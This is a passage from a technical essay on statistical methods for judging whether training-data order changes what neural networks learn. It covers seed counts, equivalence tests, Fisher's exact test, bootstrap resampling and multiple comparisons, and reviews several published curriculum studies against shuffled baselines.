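where the χ² values are percentiles of the chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With three runs, this is 0.5s to 6.3s. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points comes from this calculation. If we put its two ends into their own sample-size formula, the number of seeds needed to detect 6.3 points could be anything from 3 to about 400 per arm.

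*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of three-run estimates. It reports on language models with about 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters, pretrained on differently selected text, with three seeds for each combination of model size and text. The standard deviation of the average score on the same four tasks ranged from 0.09 to 1.37 points. Some combinations may really have been more variable than others. But even if the true standard deviation σ were the same for all of them, 95% of three-run estimates would fall between 0.16σ and 1.9σ, a twelvefold range. A tiny standard deviation over three seeds may therefore only mean that those three runs happened to be similar.

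*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds. The researcher then calculates the number of runs needed from the pilot's standard deviation, s, and the smallest effect that would matter. If s happens to underestimate the true standard deviation, the main experiment will be too small. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, found that replacing s with an upper confidence bound substantially reduces this problem. For a ten-run pilot, for example, the 80% upper bound is 1.29s, which raises the number of runs needed to detect a difference of s from 16 per arm to 27.

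### Claiming that order made no difference

A non-significant result doesn't show that a curriculum had no effect, especially with two or three runs per arm. To support that claim, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which tries to rule out differences large enough to matter. The researcher chooses the smallest such difference, δ, in advance. At the 5% level, the test succeeds if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the arms' averages lies entirely between −δ and δ.

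Knopov and Shvai developed their method after an earlier experiment failed to show that two ways of training an image model were equivalent. The experiment had two runs per method. The average areas under the ROC curve were within 0.006 of each other, but the equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave p = 0.33. When they simulated the experiment using the variance of those runs, two runs per method passed the test only about 3% of the time. Passing 80% of the time would have taken 12 runs per method, even if the two methods were exactly equal.

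For two arms with the same true average, the requirement for 80% power is roughly

n ≈ 2((1.645 + 1.28)σ/δ)² ≈ 17(σ/δ)².

Ruling out an effect as large as one standard deviation therefore takes about as many runs as detecting it. A curriculum study with three runs per arm and a p-value of 0.4 can't do either, so the right conclusion is that the study was too small to show whether there was an effect of that size.

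### One curriculum run against several shuffled runs

Sometimes a researcher has only one curriculum run but can collect several shuffled ones. If the null hypothesis is true, the curriculum run is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 runs, so it scores highest with probability 1/(n + 1). This is the smallest one-sided p-value a rank test can give. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 shuffled runs, or 39 if a surprisingly low score would also count as an effect.

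A prediction interval needs fewer runs but assumes that M is normally distributed. It gives the range in which one new shuffled run should fall 95% of the time:

mean ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n),

where t is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the square root accounts for the new run's own variation, and the 1/n for the uncertainty in the mean.

| Shuffled runs | 95% range for the true SD | Half-width of the prediction interval | Smallest p-value from ranks |
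|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5s to 6.3s | 5.0s | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.6s to 2.9s | 3.0s | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.7s to 1.8s | 2.4s | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.8s to 1.5s | 2.1s | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.9s to 1.2s | 2.0s | 0.01 |

In the first section's worked example, the curriculum run scored 60 and there were six shuffled runs, which gives a half-width of 2.8s. With the narrow spread, the interval is 35 to 46, so the curriculum run is well outside it. With the wide spread, the interval is −14 to 101, which includes every possible score on a test marked out of 100, so no curriculum run could have fallen outside it.

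With three runs, the interval is very wide even when the spread looks modest. For Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three seeds, it is about 52% to 96%. The interval can also be far too narrow if the distribution of M has two peaks and all three runs come from the same one.

More shuffled runs help only up to a point, because the single curriculum run has its own random variation. Even with unlimited shuffled runs, the effect must be about 2.8 standard deviations for the comparison to have 80% power. With sixteen runs per arm, the comparison has the same power for an effect about a third that size.

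When a researcher has many new runs but only one baseline run, such as a published model, Sellam and colleagues recommend calculating an interval from the new runs and reporting where the baseline falls. They advise interpreting the result conservatively, because the variation among baseline runs can't be estimated from a single run.

### Changed odds

When networks settle into distinct solutions, it makes more sense to count the runs that reach each one than to average their scores. For example, nine of ten curriculum runs might learn the hierarchical rule for forming questions, compared with five of ten shuffled runs.

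| | Learned the rule | Didn't learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | 9 | 1 |
| Shuffled | 5 | 5 |

Fisher's exact test takes the total of 14 successes as given and asks how often chance would divide them at least this unevenly between the arms. There are C(20, 14) = 38,760 ways to choose which 14 of the 20 runs succeed, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The probability of exactly nine successes in the curriculum arm is

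C(10, 9) × C(10, 5) / C(20, 14) = 0.065.

Adding the 0.005 probability of ten curriculum successes gives a one-sided p-value of 0.07. Including the equally uneven splits in favour of shuffling gives a two-sided p-value of 0.14. With ten runs per arm, even a rise from 50% to 90% is therefore not significant. If the tenth curriculum run had also succeeded, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.03.

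Detecting a true change in success rate from 50% to 90% with 80% power takes about 24 runs per arm, and detecting a change from 60% to 80% takes about 90. If only a few curriculum runs are possible, extra shuffled runs can help. For example, nine successes in ten curriculum runs against 50 in 100 shuffled runs would give p ≈ 0.02. The same large set of shuffled runs can also serve as the baseline for several curricula.

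As with failed runs, the researcher has to fix the cut-off in advance, because choosing the one that best separates the arms makes the p-value too small. Counting runs above the cut-off also discards information when M is continuous, because a run just above it counts the same as a run far above it.

### A solution that shuffled runs never reach

The most striking claim is that a curriculum produces a mechanism that random order never does. No finite number of shuffled runs can prove "never", but they can limit how common the solution is. If shuffled training produces it with probability q, then n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that would still give such a result at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound is

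q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a solution appears in none of 10 shuffled runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on how often it occurs is 26%, so a researcher can say only that it probably occurs in fewer than about a quarter of such runs. With 100 runs, the limit is 3%. For a large number of runs n, the limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three.

Rare solutions occur in the experiments described earlier. About 2% of the networks that Liška and colleagues trained learned to chain lookup tables, and a baseline would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one that did. In Yang and Park's city experiment, three of 278 pretraining runs reached the top tier. A baseline of 100 such runs would include none from that tier about a third of the time.

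In the rule of three, n has to be the number of trained networks. Kirouane and Petrocheilos instead used the number of questions, for a model that reasoned in Greek on none of 1,000. Their upper bound of 0.3% applies to that model's answers to similar questions, so it can't be used to predict what another training run would do.

An upper bound on q doesn't show that the curriculum matters, because curriculum runs may rarely find the solution either. Fisher's test can again be used to compare the two success rates. If four of ten curriculum runs find a solution that none of ten shuffled runs finds, the two-sided p-value is 0.09, and with five of ten it is 0.03. If there is only one curriculum run and it finds the solution, while none of ten shuffled runs does, the p-value is 1/11, the same as the rank bound.

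Defining the new solution from the same runs used to test for it can also mislead. Any two networks differ if described in enough detail, so a curriculum run will always have some feature that no shuffled run shares. A fair test would define the new solution from the first curriculum run, then look for it in new curriculum runs and in the shuffled baseline.

### Resampling both seeds and test examples

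Each run's score usually comes from a limited set of test examples, and a different set might have favoured the other arm. Statistical tests that compare only the runs' scores therefore apply only to that particular set. Knopov and Shvai point out that if one method happens to suit the chosen examples, the advantage affects all its runs equally. It doesn't appear in the spread between runs, and more runs won't remove it.

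The multi-bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues deals with both kinds of uncertainty. An ordinary bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly drawing new samples, with replacement, from the data at hand. For a comparison between two sets of independently trained networks, the multi-bootstrap works as follows:

1. Draw as many seeds as there are in the first arm, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all. Do the same separately for the second arm.
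2. Draw a new set of test examples with replacement, and use it for both arms.
3. Calculate the average score of each arm on these runs and examples, and record the difference.
4. Repeat this many times (Sellam and colleagues use 1,000).

The one-sided p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign. In a paired design, both arms use the same draw of seeds. If each pretrained model has several fine-tuning runs, the procedure averages over those runs, so 100 fine-tuning runs of five models don't count as 100 independent networks.

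Sellam and colleagues used this method to compare two ways of reducing gender bias. The short extra training on pronoun-swapped text described earlier gave an average bias correlation of 0.256, while pretraining 25 new models entirely on such text gave 0.192.

| What the bootstrap resamples | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Test examples only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

The bias score comes from only 60 occupations, and a different 60 could have given a different answer. A researcher who accounted only for variation between seeds would have reported a clearly significant improvement. If the bootstrap results were roughly normally distributed, the p-values imply standard errors of about 0.03 for seeds alone, 0.04 for examples alone and 0.06 for both together.

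Papers more often make the opposite mistake and calculate error bars from the test examples alone. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiments, two runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2% and 68.7%. The usual error bar for a benchmark of 1,000 questions like theirs is ±3.4 points, so the error bars for these two runs don't overlap. A reader would have concluded that one training method was better, even though both runs used the same method.

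The multi-bootstrap is a poor choice with very few seeds because its mathematical justification assumes many. With three runs per arm, resampling underestimates the variance of each average by about a third. If all three curriculum runs beat all three shuffled runs on every resampled test set, no resample will reverse the sign of the difference, and the p-value will be 0. A permutation test on the same runs would give 0.05.

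### Testing many probes at once

Mechanism studies usually use more than one measure. The smaller version of BERT has 144 attention heads, and a researcher might compare the effect of removing each one in curriculum and shuffled networks. If the curriculum did nothing, about seven of the 144 comparisons would, on average, be significant at the 5% level. With 20 independent probes, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

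The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads, each p-value would have to be below 0.00035. A one-sided permutation test with five runs per arm can't produce a p-value below 0.004, so no head could pass, however large its effect. The test would need at least seven runs per arm, and even then a head could pass only if its two groups of runs were almost completely separated.

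A permutation test on the largest difference usually has more power. For each head, the researcher divides the difference between the arms by that head's standard deviation, then records the largest result among the 144. The researcher then reassigns the curriculum and shuffled labels among the networks, keeping each network's measurements together, and records the largest result for each assignment. The p-value is the share of assignments whose largest result is at least as big as the real one. With five runs per arm, it can be as low as 1/252, however many heads are tested. The test also automatically accounts for heads that behave alike.

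Both methods assume that a probe measures the same thing in every network. But when networks start from different random weights, the third head in the fifth layer of one has no particular connection with the head in that position in another. Defining a probe by function is safer, for example as the effect of removing whichever head best tracks nesting.

Researchers can also try any number of probes on the first few networks, choose the most promising, and then train new curriculum and shuffled networks to test only that probe. This takes more runs but needs no correction for multiple comparisons. It also guards against false positives from choices that are hard to count, such as which layers or prompts to try.

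### Getting more from a limited budget

What we can learn from a set of runs depends on what varies between them. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied this on five tasks, including image classification and fine-tuning BERT. The ideal way to estimate a method's average performance is to redo everything for each run, including the search for good training settings such as the step size. This took 1,070 hours for 100 runs. Searching once and using the same settings for all 100 runs took 21 hours.

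The cheaper method has a cost, because all the runs share one arbitrary choice of settings. If this gives their results an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean of k runs is

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρσ².

The second term doesn't shrink towards zero as k grows, so k such runs are equivalent to only k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, 100 runs are equivalent to about nine independent runs, and no number of runs can be equivalent to more than ten.

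Bouthillier and colleagues lowered the correlation without extra computation by varying everything else. When they varied only the initialization, which they describe as the predominant practice, 100 runs estimated average performance only as well as about two ideal runs at most. When they also varied the data order, the division into training and test data and all the other random choices, 100 runs did as well as between two and 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. Varying more choices can make individual runs differ more, but it makes their average a better estimate of how the method usually performs.

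This is another reason to vary the initialization and the order from run to run, as recommended in the previous section. If possible, each run should also use a new sample of training and test data. The curriculum and the shuffled baseline should get the same amount of tuning, since a difference in tuning could look like an effect of order.

Bouthillier and colleagues also propose reporting the probability that one run of a new method beats one run of the old. They call a result significant if the confidence interval for this probability lies above 0.5, and meaningful if the interval also extends past 0.75. In the permutation example above, a curriculum run scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairings, or 94%. If scores are normally distributed and equally variable in both arms, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of 0.95 standard deviations, which is about the size of effect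 that 16 runs per arm can detect.

In their simulations, comparing one run of each method gave false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Their proposed criterion, with 50 runs per method, gave false positives about 5% of the time and missed about 30%. Averaging 50 runs but requiring a fixed improvement of about two standard deviations missed about 90%, because the threshold did not shrink as the averages became more precise.

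### When a model can be trained only once

Training the largest language models this many times is too expensive. A common objection is that requiring repeated runs for publication would prevent anyone from studying curricula at the scale that matters most. Cost is a good reason for doing only one run, but it doesn't make that run more informative. Three cheaper sources provide evidence about the spread between runs, though each is incomplete.

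Researchers can measure M on existing networks trained from many seeds, such as the 25 MultiBERTs or the ten PolyPythias runs at each size. This takes little compute and can reveal that M varies too much for a single run to support any claim. But it doesn't show how much M varies in a different model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge this limit for their own 7.7-point range, which they measured on one model family and could only assume for the others.

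A suite can serve as the random-order baseline if the researcher trains the curriculum run with exactly the same code, data and settings. If one curriculum run beats all 25 MultiBERTs, the p-value is 1/26, or about 0.04. If it beats all ten PolyPythias runs, the p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. However, matching someone else's training exactly is hard. Sellam and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the original BERT, which scored higher on a paraphrase task than all 25 of their models, and they suspect that differences in the training setup may be partly responsible. A researcher can catch the larger discrepancies by training at least one shuffled network with the new code and checking that its score falls within the suite's range.

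**Branching late in training.** *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that puts each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of pretraining and leaves the addresses out for the rest. The method raised a 1.6-billion-parameter model's average score on ten tasks from 55.7 to 56.7, but the researchers had the resources for only one run per experiment. To estimate the spread between runs, they took the model trained without addresses at the 90% point and finished its training on three different sets of text. The average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1, although the standard deviation on single tasks was as high as 0.9.

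Each extra branch takes only about a tenth of the compute of a full run, but the branches share an initialization and the first 90% of their data. *The Butterfly Effect* found that networks are most sensitive to small changes at the very start of training, so late branches probably understate the full spread. If the true standard deviation of the average were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.57, and a gain of 1.0 would no longer be significant. Late branching does suit a curriculum that changes only the last part of training, because the shuffled branches are a proper baseline for the curriculum branches, though only for networks that share that beginning.

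Another option is to repeat the comparison many times on smaller models. An earlier study had reported that the initial training on strings of brackets, mentioned in the previous section, reduced the text needed to train a one-billion-parameter model by 33%, but this result came from one run. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tested the method on smaller models in six languages, with three seeds for each setup.

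The paper reports detailed results for 48 setups with its smallest models. All three seeds showed a gain in 20 of these setups and a loss in six, while in the other 22 the seeds disagreed about whether the method helped. If each seed were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, we would expect six consistent gains, six consistent losses and 36 disagreements. The method therefore seems to help more often than chance would explain, particularly in English, where seven of the eight setups showed consistent gains. However, the setups aren't fully independent, because several share the same baseline runs. In nearly half the setups, a researcher with one seed could have reported either a gain or a loss.

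Small models can show that an effect is fragile, but not how large it is in a bigger model, where both the effect and the spread between runs may be different. For example, the two PolyPythias runs that went wrong were both at the largest size, and nothing in the four smaller sizes would have predicted them. Repeated runs are sometimes feasible even above a billion parameters. Kim, Chung and colleagues trained three seeds per combination at 3.3 billion. When a model is too large to train repeatedly, a researcher can report the large run as a single observation, alongside a properly replicated experiment at the largest size the budget allows.

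## Published claims that data order changed a mechanism, held to the baseline

The best-known claim that data order changes what a network learns comes from Elman (1993), *Learning and development in neural networks*. Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. The network failed when the text included complex sentences from the beginning and succeeded when training started with simple ones, an approach Elman called "starting small". Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, couldn't reproduce the advantage. Their networks did at least as well when trained on the full language throughout. They attributed much of the disagreement to Elman's very small initial weights. A recurrent network with tiny weights carries almost no information from one word to the next, so it makes little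 progress at first. The apparent need to start with simple sentences may have been a side effect of the initialization.

Recent studies of curricula often examine the networks' internals as well as their performance. They compare anywhere from one run per condition to a hundred.

### One hundred seeds on two copying tasks

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) provide the best-replicated evidence in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of five symbols. Each sequence contains four example strings with their answers, then a fifth string that the network has to answer. In some sequences the answer is always the first symbol of the string, and in others it is always the last. The network has to use the four examples to work out which rule applies.

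In the balanced condition, half the sequences used each rule throughout training. In the imbalanced condition, 90% of the sequences used the copy-last rule at the start, and this share fell gradually to 50%. Bruijns and colleagues trained 100 seeds in each condition and counted a run as generalizing if it scored at least 90% on new sequences. All 100 imbalanced runs generalized, compared with 22 of the balanced runs. The other 78 reached a low training loss by memorizing, and on new sequences they guessed between the first and last symbols.

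Chance can't explain this difference. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of roughly 10⁻³⁵, and the 95% interval for the balanced success rate is 14% to 31%. If the true success rates were 100% and 22%, a study with only seven seeds per condition would have about an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

The result also held when the networks received new sequences on every pass instead of a fixed set of 20,000. Nineteen of the 20 imbalanced runs generalized, and none of the 20 balanced runs did. But Bruijns and colleagues also varied the training settings, with ten seeds for each, and found a few in which balanced runs generalized consistently. The size of the advantage therefore depends on the training settings, as it did for BERT runs that failed because of a faulty optimizer.

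### Separate and shared circuits

To find out how the networks solved the tasks, Bruijns and colleagues first replaced the second attention layer's output with its average over many sequences. This removes whatever the layer computed about the particular sequence.

| Accuracy without second-layer attention | Copy-first | Copy-last |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced runs | 2.1% | 99.1% |
| Balanced runs that generalized | 51.9% | 42.9% |

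They conclude that the balanced networks use second-layer attention for both tasks, while the imbalanced networks need it only for copy-first. But a network that had lost all information about the rule and always copied the last symbol would give nearly the same result as the imbalanced runs. It would score about 100% on copy-last and 2% on copy-first, where the first and last symbols match by chance in one string out of 50. Taken alone, the ablation result could therefore reflect a default answer that the network learned early, not a separate circuit that recognizes when to copy the last symbol.

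Activation patching provides stronger evidence. The researchers ran each network on a normal sequence, then changed the answers in the four examples so that they followed the other rule. This reduced accuracy under the original rule to about 3%. They then restored one part of the network's computation from the normal run and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned:

recovery = (patched accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (normal accuracy − corrupted accuracy).

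The table gives the mean and standard deviation of recovery across runs. In attention, the keys help determine which positions the network uses information from, and the values determine what that information is. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately.

| Restored in layer 2 | Imbalanced, copy-first | Imbalanced, copy-last | Balanced, copy-first | Balanced, copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
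| Keys | 81.2% (20.7) | 39.0% (34.4) | 99.8% (0.3) | 99.3% (0.6) |
| Values | 19.7% (22.8) | 19.3% (21.6) | 0.7% (0.5) | 0.5% (0.6) |
| Keys and values | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |
| Input to the feed-forward block | 54.9% (37.1) | 89.3% (23.8) | 0.2% (0.2) | 0.1% (0.2) |

In the balanced networks, information about the rule passed through the keys for both tasks, with almost no variation between runs. In the imbalanced networks, copy-last relied mainly on the feed-forward block and copy-first mainly on the keys. Copy-last recovery through the feed-forward block differed by 89 points between the balanced and imbalanced networks. The standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points if the figures cover 100 imbalanced runs, or 4.3 if they cover 30, the number of seeds given in an appendix. Either way, the difference is far outside the spread of the baseline.

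"Separate circuits" is still too strong a description of the imbalanced networks. Restoring the keys and values together recovered both tasks completely, so attention alone could support either one. Bruijns and colleagues acknowledge this and say the difference is in the primary route. The large standard deviations also show that the imbalanced runs differed from one another much more than the balanced runs did. Some relied heavily on the keys for copy-last, while others hardly used them.

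The difference affected later training. Bruijns and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to refuse one task but still answer the other. Balanced networks also refused many questions on the task they were supposed to answer, especially early in fine-tuning, while imbalanced networks rarely did. Across all the two-layer runs and settings, networks with more specialized components wrongly refused fewer questions (r = −0.70). With four layers, the correlation was only −0.21, so specialization accounted for about 4% of the variance, compared with 49% in the two-layer networks.

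### The runs left out of the circuit comparison

The circuit comparison uses all of the imbalanced runs but only the 22 balanced runs that generalized. This is reasonable, since a memorizing network has no general copying circuit to examine, but it limits the claim about shared circuits to fewer than a quarter of the balanced runs. It could also introduce selection bias. Perhaps some initial weights favour a shared circuit under any data mixture, and only networks with those weights generalize in the balanced condition.

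The published averages make this an unlikely explanation for the whole difference. If it were correct, about 22 of the 100 imbalanced runs would also have had the shared circuit, with almost no copy-last recovery through the feed-forward block. But the average recovery was 89.3%, and since a run can't recover much more than 100%, at most about 11 of the 100 could have been at zero. Comparing the 22 balanced networks with imbalanced networks that started from the same weights would test the explanation more directly.

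### Order or proportions

More seriously, the two conditions differ in their overall mixture of tasks. A steady change from 90:10 to 50:50 averages 70:30. The schedule in the appendix holds 90:10 for 10 passes, moves to 50:50 over the next 80 and stays there for the last 30, which averages about 67:33. The balanced networks saw the two tasks equally often, so either the order or the proportions could have caused the difference.

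Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the proportions may be enough. Bruijns and colleagues trained networks on constant mixtures of 85:15 and 15:85, with five seeds each, and all of them generalized. If the true success rate were still 22%, all five runs with a given mixture would generalize only about once in 1,900 attempts. These networks also refused fewer of the wrong questions after fine-tuning, but they took longer to generalize than those trained on the changing mixture.

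Bruijns and colleagues call the constant mixtures an implicit curriculum because the network learns the more common task first. This may well be how the effect works, since learning one task before the other could give each its own route through the network, whereas learning both together could favour a shared one. But the order in which a network learns its tasks is not the order in which it sees its data. A constant mixture has no ordering rule, so the experiment shows that an uneven mixture can produce the benefit without a curriculum. The missing control is a shuffled run with a constant mixture of about two to one, which would match the overall exposure in the main experiment.

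### A second experiment with equal exposure

The paper's other experiment avoids this problem. Four-layer transformers learned short descriptions of people in an artificial language, with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". Some training sentences broke these rules. In one condition, the share of rule-breaking sentences rose from 5% to 80%, and in the other it stayed at 40%. Bruijns and colleagues set the schedule so that the average share was the same in both. They trained 20 seeds in each condition and then fine-tuned every network only on sentences that followed the rules.

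After fine-tuning, both groups of networks produced almost no rule-breaking sentences when they generated text freely. But when given the beginning of a sentence that triggered a rule, the networks whose early training data contained few violations were significantly less likely to complete it in a way that broke the rule.

Other networks were trained on the reverse schedule, from 80% violations to 5%. At the end of pretraining, they were less likely to break the rules than networks on the original schedule, as we would expect after a long period of mostly correct sentences. But fine-tuning helped them less, and they ended up about as bad as networks that had seen 80% violations throughout. Networks on the original schedule ended up about as good as those that had seen only 5%. The early data therefore had an effect that later data and fine-tuning didn't remove.

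The networks trained on the rising schedule also depended more on first-layer attention to the word that triggered the rule than those trained on a constant 40% mixture. Blocking that attention made them break the rules more often, without making their sentences ungrammatical, and the effect was significantly smaller in the constant-mixture networks. This is good evidence that data order changed a mechanism in a small synthetic task. The published internal comparison covers only the rising and constant mixtures, so the same measurements for the reversed schedule would make the evidence stronger.

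### Sorted pretraining text and a single shuffle

Elgaar and Amiri make a more modest claim about mechanisms, based on much larger models. They pretrained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on about 300 billion tokens of text, either in random order or sorted by one of three scores: the typical age at which people learn its words, how common the words are, or the variety of its verbs. They also trained one-billion-parameter models, but only on the random and verb-variety orders.

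They mainly conclude that the curricula didn't create new phases of training. They fitted a hidden Markov model to 14 statistics of each checkpoint's weights, the method that Van der Wal and colleagues had used on PolyPythias. The same five states described the 14-million-parameter runs under all four orders. The orders differed only in how long the runs stayed in each state. Word-frequency runs, for instance, spent more time in the second state, while runs under the other two curricula spent more time in the third.

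This is evidence that training followed a similar overall course, but it can't establish that the networks learned the same mechanisms. The statistics summarize properties such as the size and spread of the weights, and two different circuits could produce similar summaries. The differences in time spent are also weak evidence, because there were only three seeds per order.

A clearer difference appeared in the output layer, which turns a model's final activations into predictions of the next token. Elgaar and Amiri measured how unevenly this layer treats different directions in its input. If σᵢ are its r singular values, which describe how strongly it stretches each direction, and pᵢ = σᵢ/Σⱼσⱼ, the measure is

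H = Σᵢ pᵢ log(r pᵢ).

This measure is zero when all the singular values are equal and grows as a few of them dominate. Late in training, it rose sharply in the randomly ordered models with up to 160 million parameters, and their loss got worse. It did not spike in the models trained on sorted data. At 410 million parameters, the random and sorted orders differed little.

If each of the four orders were equally likely to produce the spike at any given size, the random order would produce it at all four sizes by chance only once in 256 times. This assumes a separate random shuffle for each size, but the paper describes only one. If all four models used it, that one shuffle could by chance have caused all four spikes. Other researchers had already found that small models can saturate in this way, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

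It is also unclear which feature of the sorted orders prevented the spike. Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variety order for the 31-million-parameter model. The measure rose earlier and further than with the original order but still ended well below its value under the shuffle. Sorting in either direction therefore seems to help, perhaps because it changes when the model sees each source of text.

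### Nine points on one grammar test

Elgaar and Amiri also tested the final models on the grammar benchmark BLiMP. The largest gain they highlight is on a test of questions and clauses with a missing object, where guessing scores 50%. A model should reject a sentence such as "Ann learned what Tom sold the car".

| Parameters | Random order | Verb variety | Age of learning | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
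| 14 million | 42.4% | 54.6% | 53.1% | 42.9% |
| 31 million | 55.5% | 74.2% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| 70 million | 63.9% | 77.5% | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| 160 million | 75.0% | 76.2% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| 410 million | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.7% | 85.4% |

The verb-variety order beats the random order by 8.8 points on average. Almost all of the gain comes from the three smallest models, and at 14 million parameters both scores are close to chance. Elgaar and Amiri describe the effects of curricula on grammar as sparse and sometimes negative, and don't claim a general improvement. They suggest that early exposure to varied verbs may help with this construction.

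BLiMP contains 67 tests, so three curricula give 201 chances to find a difference. Suppose that scores on a typical test have a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds. The difference between two single runs, averaged over five model sizes, would have a standard deviation of 5√2/√5, or 3.2 points. Even if order had no effect, the largest of 201 independent differences would then typically be about 8.7 points, which is almost exactly the size of the published gain.

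In another test, on phrases such as "at most three", the word-frequency order averaged 14 points below the random order, which the paper presents as a drawback of that curriculum. But the verb-variety and age-of-learning orders were also below the random order, by 13 and 9 points. Sorted text may be bad for learning these phrases, or the random runs may have been unusually good at them. The paper used only one shuffle, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

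### PolyPythias as the missing baseline

The fifty PolyPythias runs could settle much of this without new pretraining. They include ten seeds at each of the same five model sizes, and Elgaar and Amiri used the original Pythia architecture and settings. The PolyPythias scores discussed earlier cover question answering and gender bias, so a researcher can't use them to calculate the spread on a BLiMP test. But the models are public, so a researcher could run BLiMP on all fifty.

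Ten shuffled runs would help show whether the gains are unusual. Their 95% prediction interval would extend about 2.4 standard deviations either side of the mean. If Elgaar and Amiri's random run was average, the 18.7-point gain at 31 million parameters would fall outside the interval as long as the standard deviation was below about 8 points. The gains at 14 and 70 million parameters would fall outside it if the standard deviations were below about 5 and 6 points, respectively.

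The researcher would also have to account for the search through 67 tests. One way is to treat one PolyPythias seed as if it were a curriculum, compare it with another seed on every test, and record the largest gain. Repeating this for many pairs would show how large the best result tends to be when both runs used shuffled data. To match the original study, each trial should include three pretend curricula and average the gains over the five sizes.

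The output-layer measure would be even easier to check, because it depends only on the weights. If nearly all ten shuffled runs at each of the smaller sizes had the late spike, an unlucky shuffle could no longer explain why the sorted runs didn't have it.

PolyPythias isn't a perfect match, because its seeds changed how documents fit into training sequences, whereas Elgaar and Amiri kept the sequences fixed and changed only their order. Despite these differences in setup, PolyPythias would be a reasonable baseline if Elgaar and Amiri's own random runs fell within its range at each model size.

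### An order that leaves a recognizable trace

LeDoux claims that a fixed data order helps a network learn modular addition from very few examples, and that the order can determine the solution it finds. His main comparison used one seed. To check it, he trained networks from six seeds with the rule-based order and from six with a random order that he repeated on every pass. Five of the networks with the rule-based order and all six with the random order generalized, so these runs give no evidence that the rule made generalization more likely.

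The run with ordinary shuffling reached only 0.30% accuracy, and he didn't repeat it. He explains that the failure agreed with established findings about shuffled training on this kind of task, and that he was paying for the experiments himself. Those findings are a legitimate reason to expect another failure, but a single run adds little evidence to them. Across the two fixed orders, 11 of 12 runs succeeded, while the one run with ordinary shuffling failed. Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of 2/13, or 0.15. A second failed run with ordinary shuffling would have reduced it to 0.03, and a third to 0.009.

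The benefit also seems to depend on scarce data. In the main experiment, the training set contained about 0.3% of the possible additions. With a smaller modulus and 26.5% of the possible additions, ordinary shuffling also succeeded, and fixed orders were only about 20% faster in a comparison on one seed.

The evidence from the networks' weights is more convincing. The networks add numbers modulo 9,973, and LeDoux looked for the strongest repeating pattern in the weights that represent those numbers. His rule sorted examples by the remainder when their first number is divided by 99, which gives the order a natural frequency of 9,973/99, or about 101. The six networks trained with this rule had different initial weights and training examples, but all of them had their strongest pattern at frequency 101, including the one that failed to generalize.

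In the instrumented run with a repeated random order, the strongest frequency early in training was 2,205. There are 4,986 possible frequencies, so six matches with a value predicted from the sorting rule would be very unlikely by chance. LeDoux also reports separately confirming the relationship between the rule and the frequency. Publishing the frequencies for the other five random-order runs would still be useful, but ordinary variation seems very unlikely to explain this result.

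His broader claim is that order accounts for about 85% of the gradient, but his measure doesn't distinguish a useful order from a random one. He compared the average gradient over a pass with the average from three shuffled passes, and attributed the component perpendicular to the shuffled average to order. By this measure, order accounted for 83% of the gradient with the rule, 84% with the repeated random order and 87% with ordinary shuffling. The paper also reports a similarity of about 0.4 between the two components, but the similarity should be zero because they are perpendicular by definition.

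### When a large effect justifies few seeds

LeDoux's argument is partly persuasive. Seven seeds per condition would usually have been enough in Bruijns and colleagues' copying experiment, and demanding a hundred from every researcher who finds that kind of difference would be wasteful.

Two runs can differ greatly by chance, as some of Li and colleagues' parenthesis networks did when only the shuffle changed. LeDoux's 99-point accuracy gap is therefore less informative than it looks. His match at frequency 101 is more informative, because ordinary runs could have landed on thousands of other values.

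A few seeds are enough when other evidence shows that shuffled runs almost never produce the result. That evidence can come from earlier experiments with the same setup, or from a specific prediction that chance would rarely satisfy. A few extra shuffled runs are also the quickest safeguard, especially in small experiments. Each copying run by Bruijns and colleagues took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

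### Teaching the parts of a circuit in order

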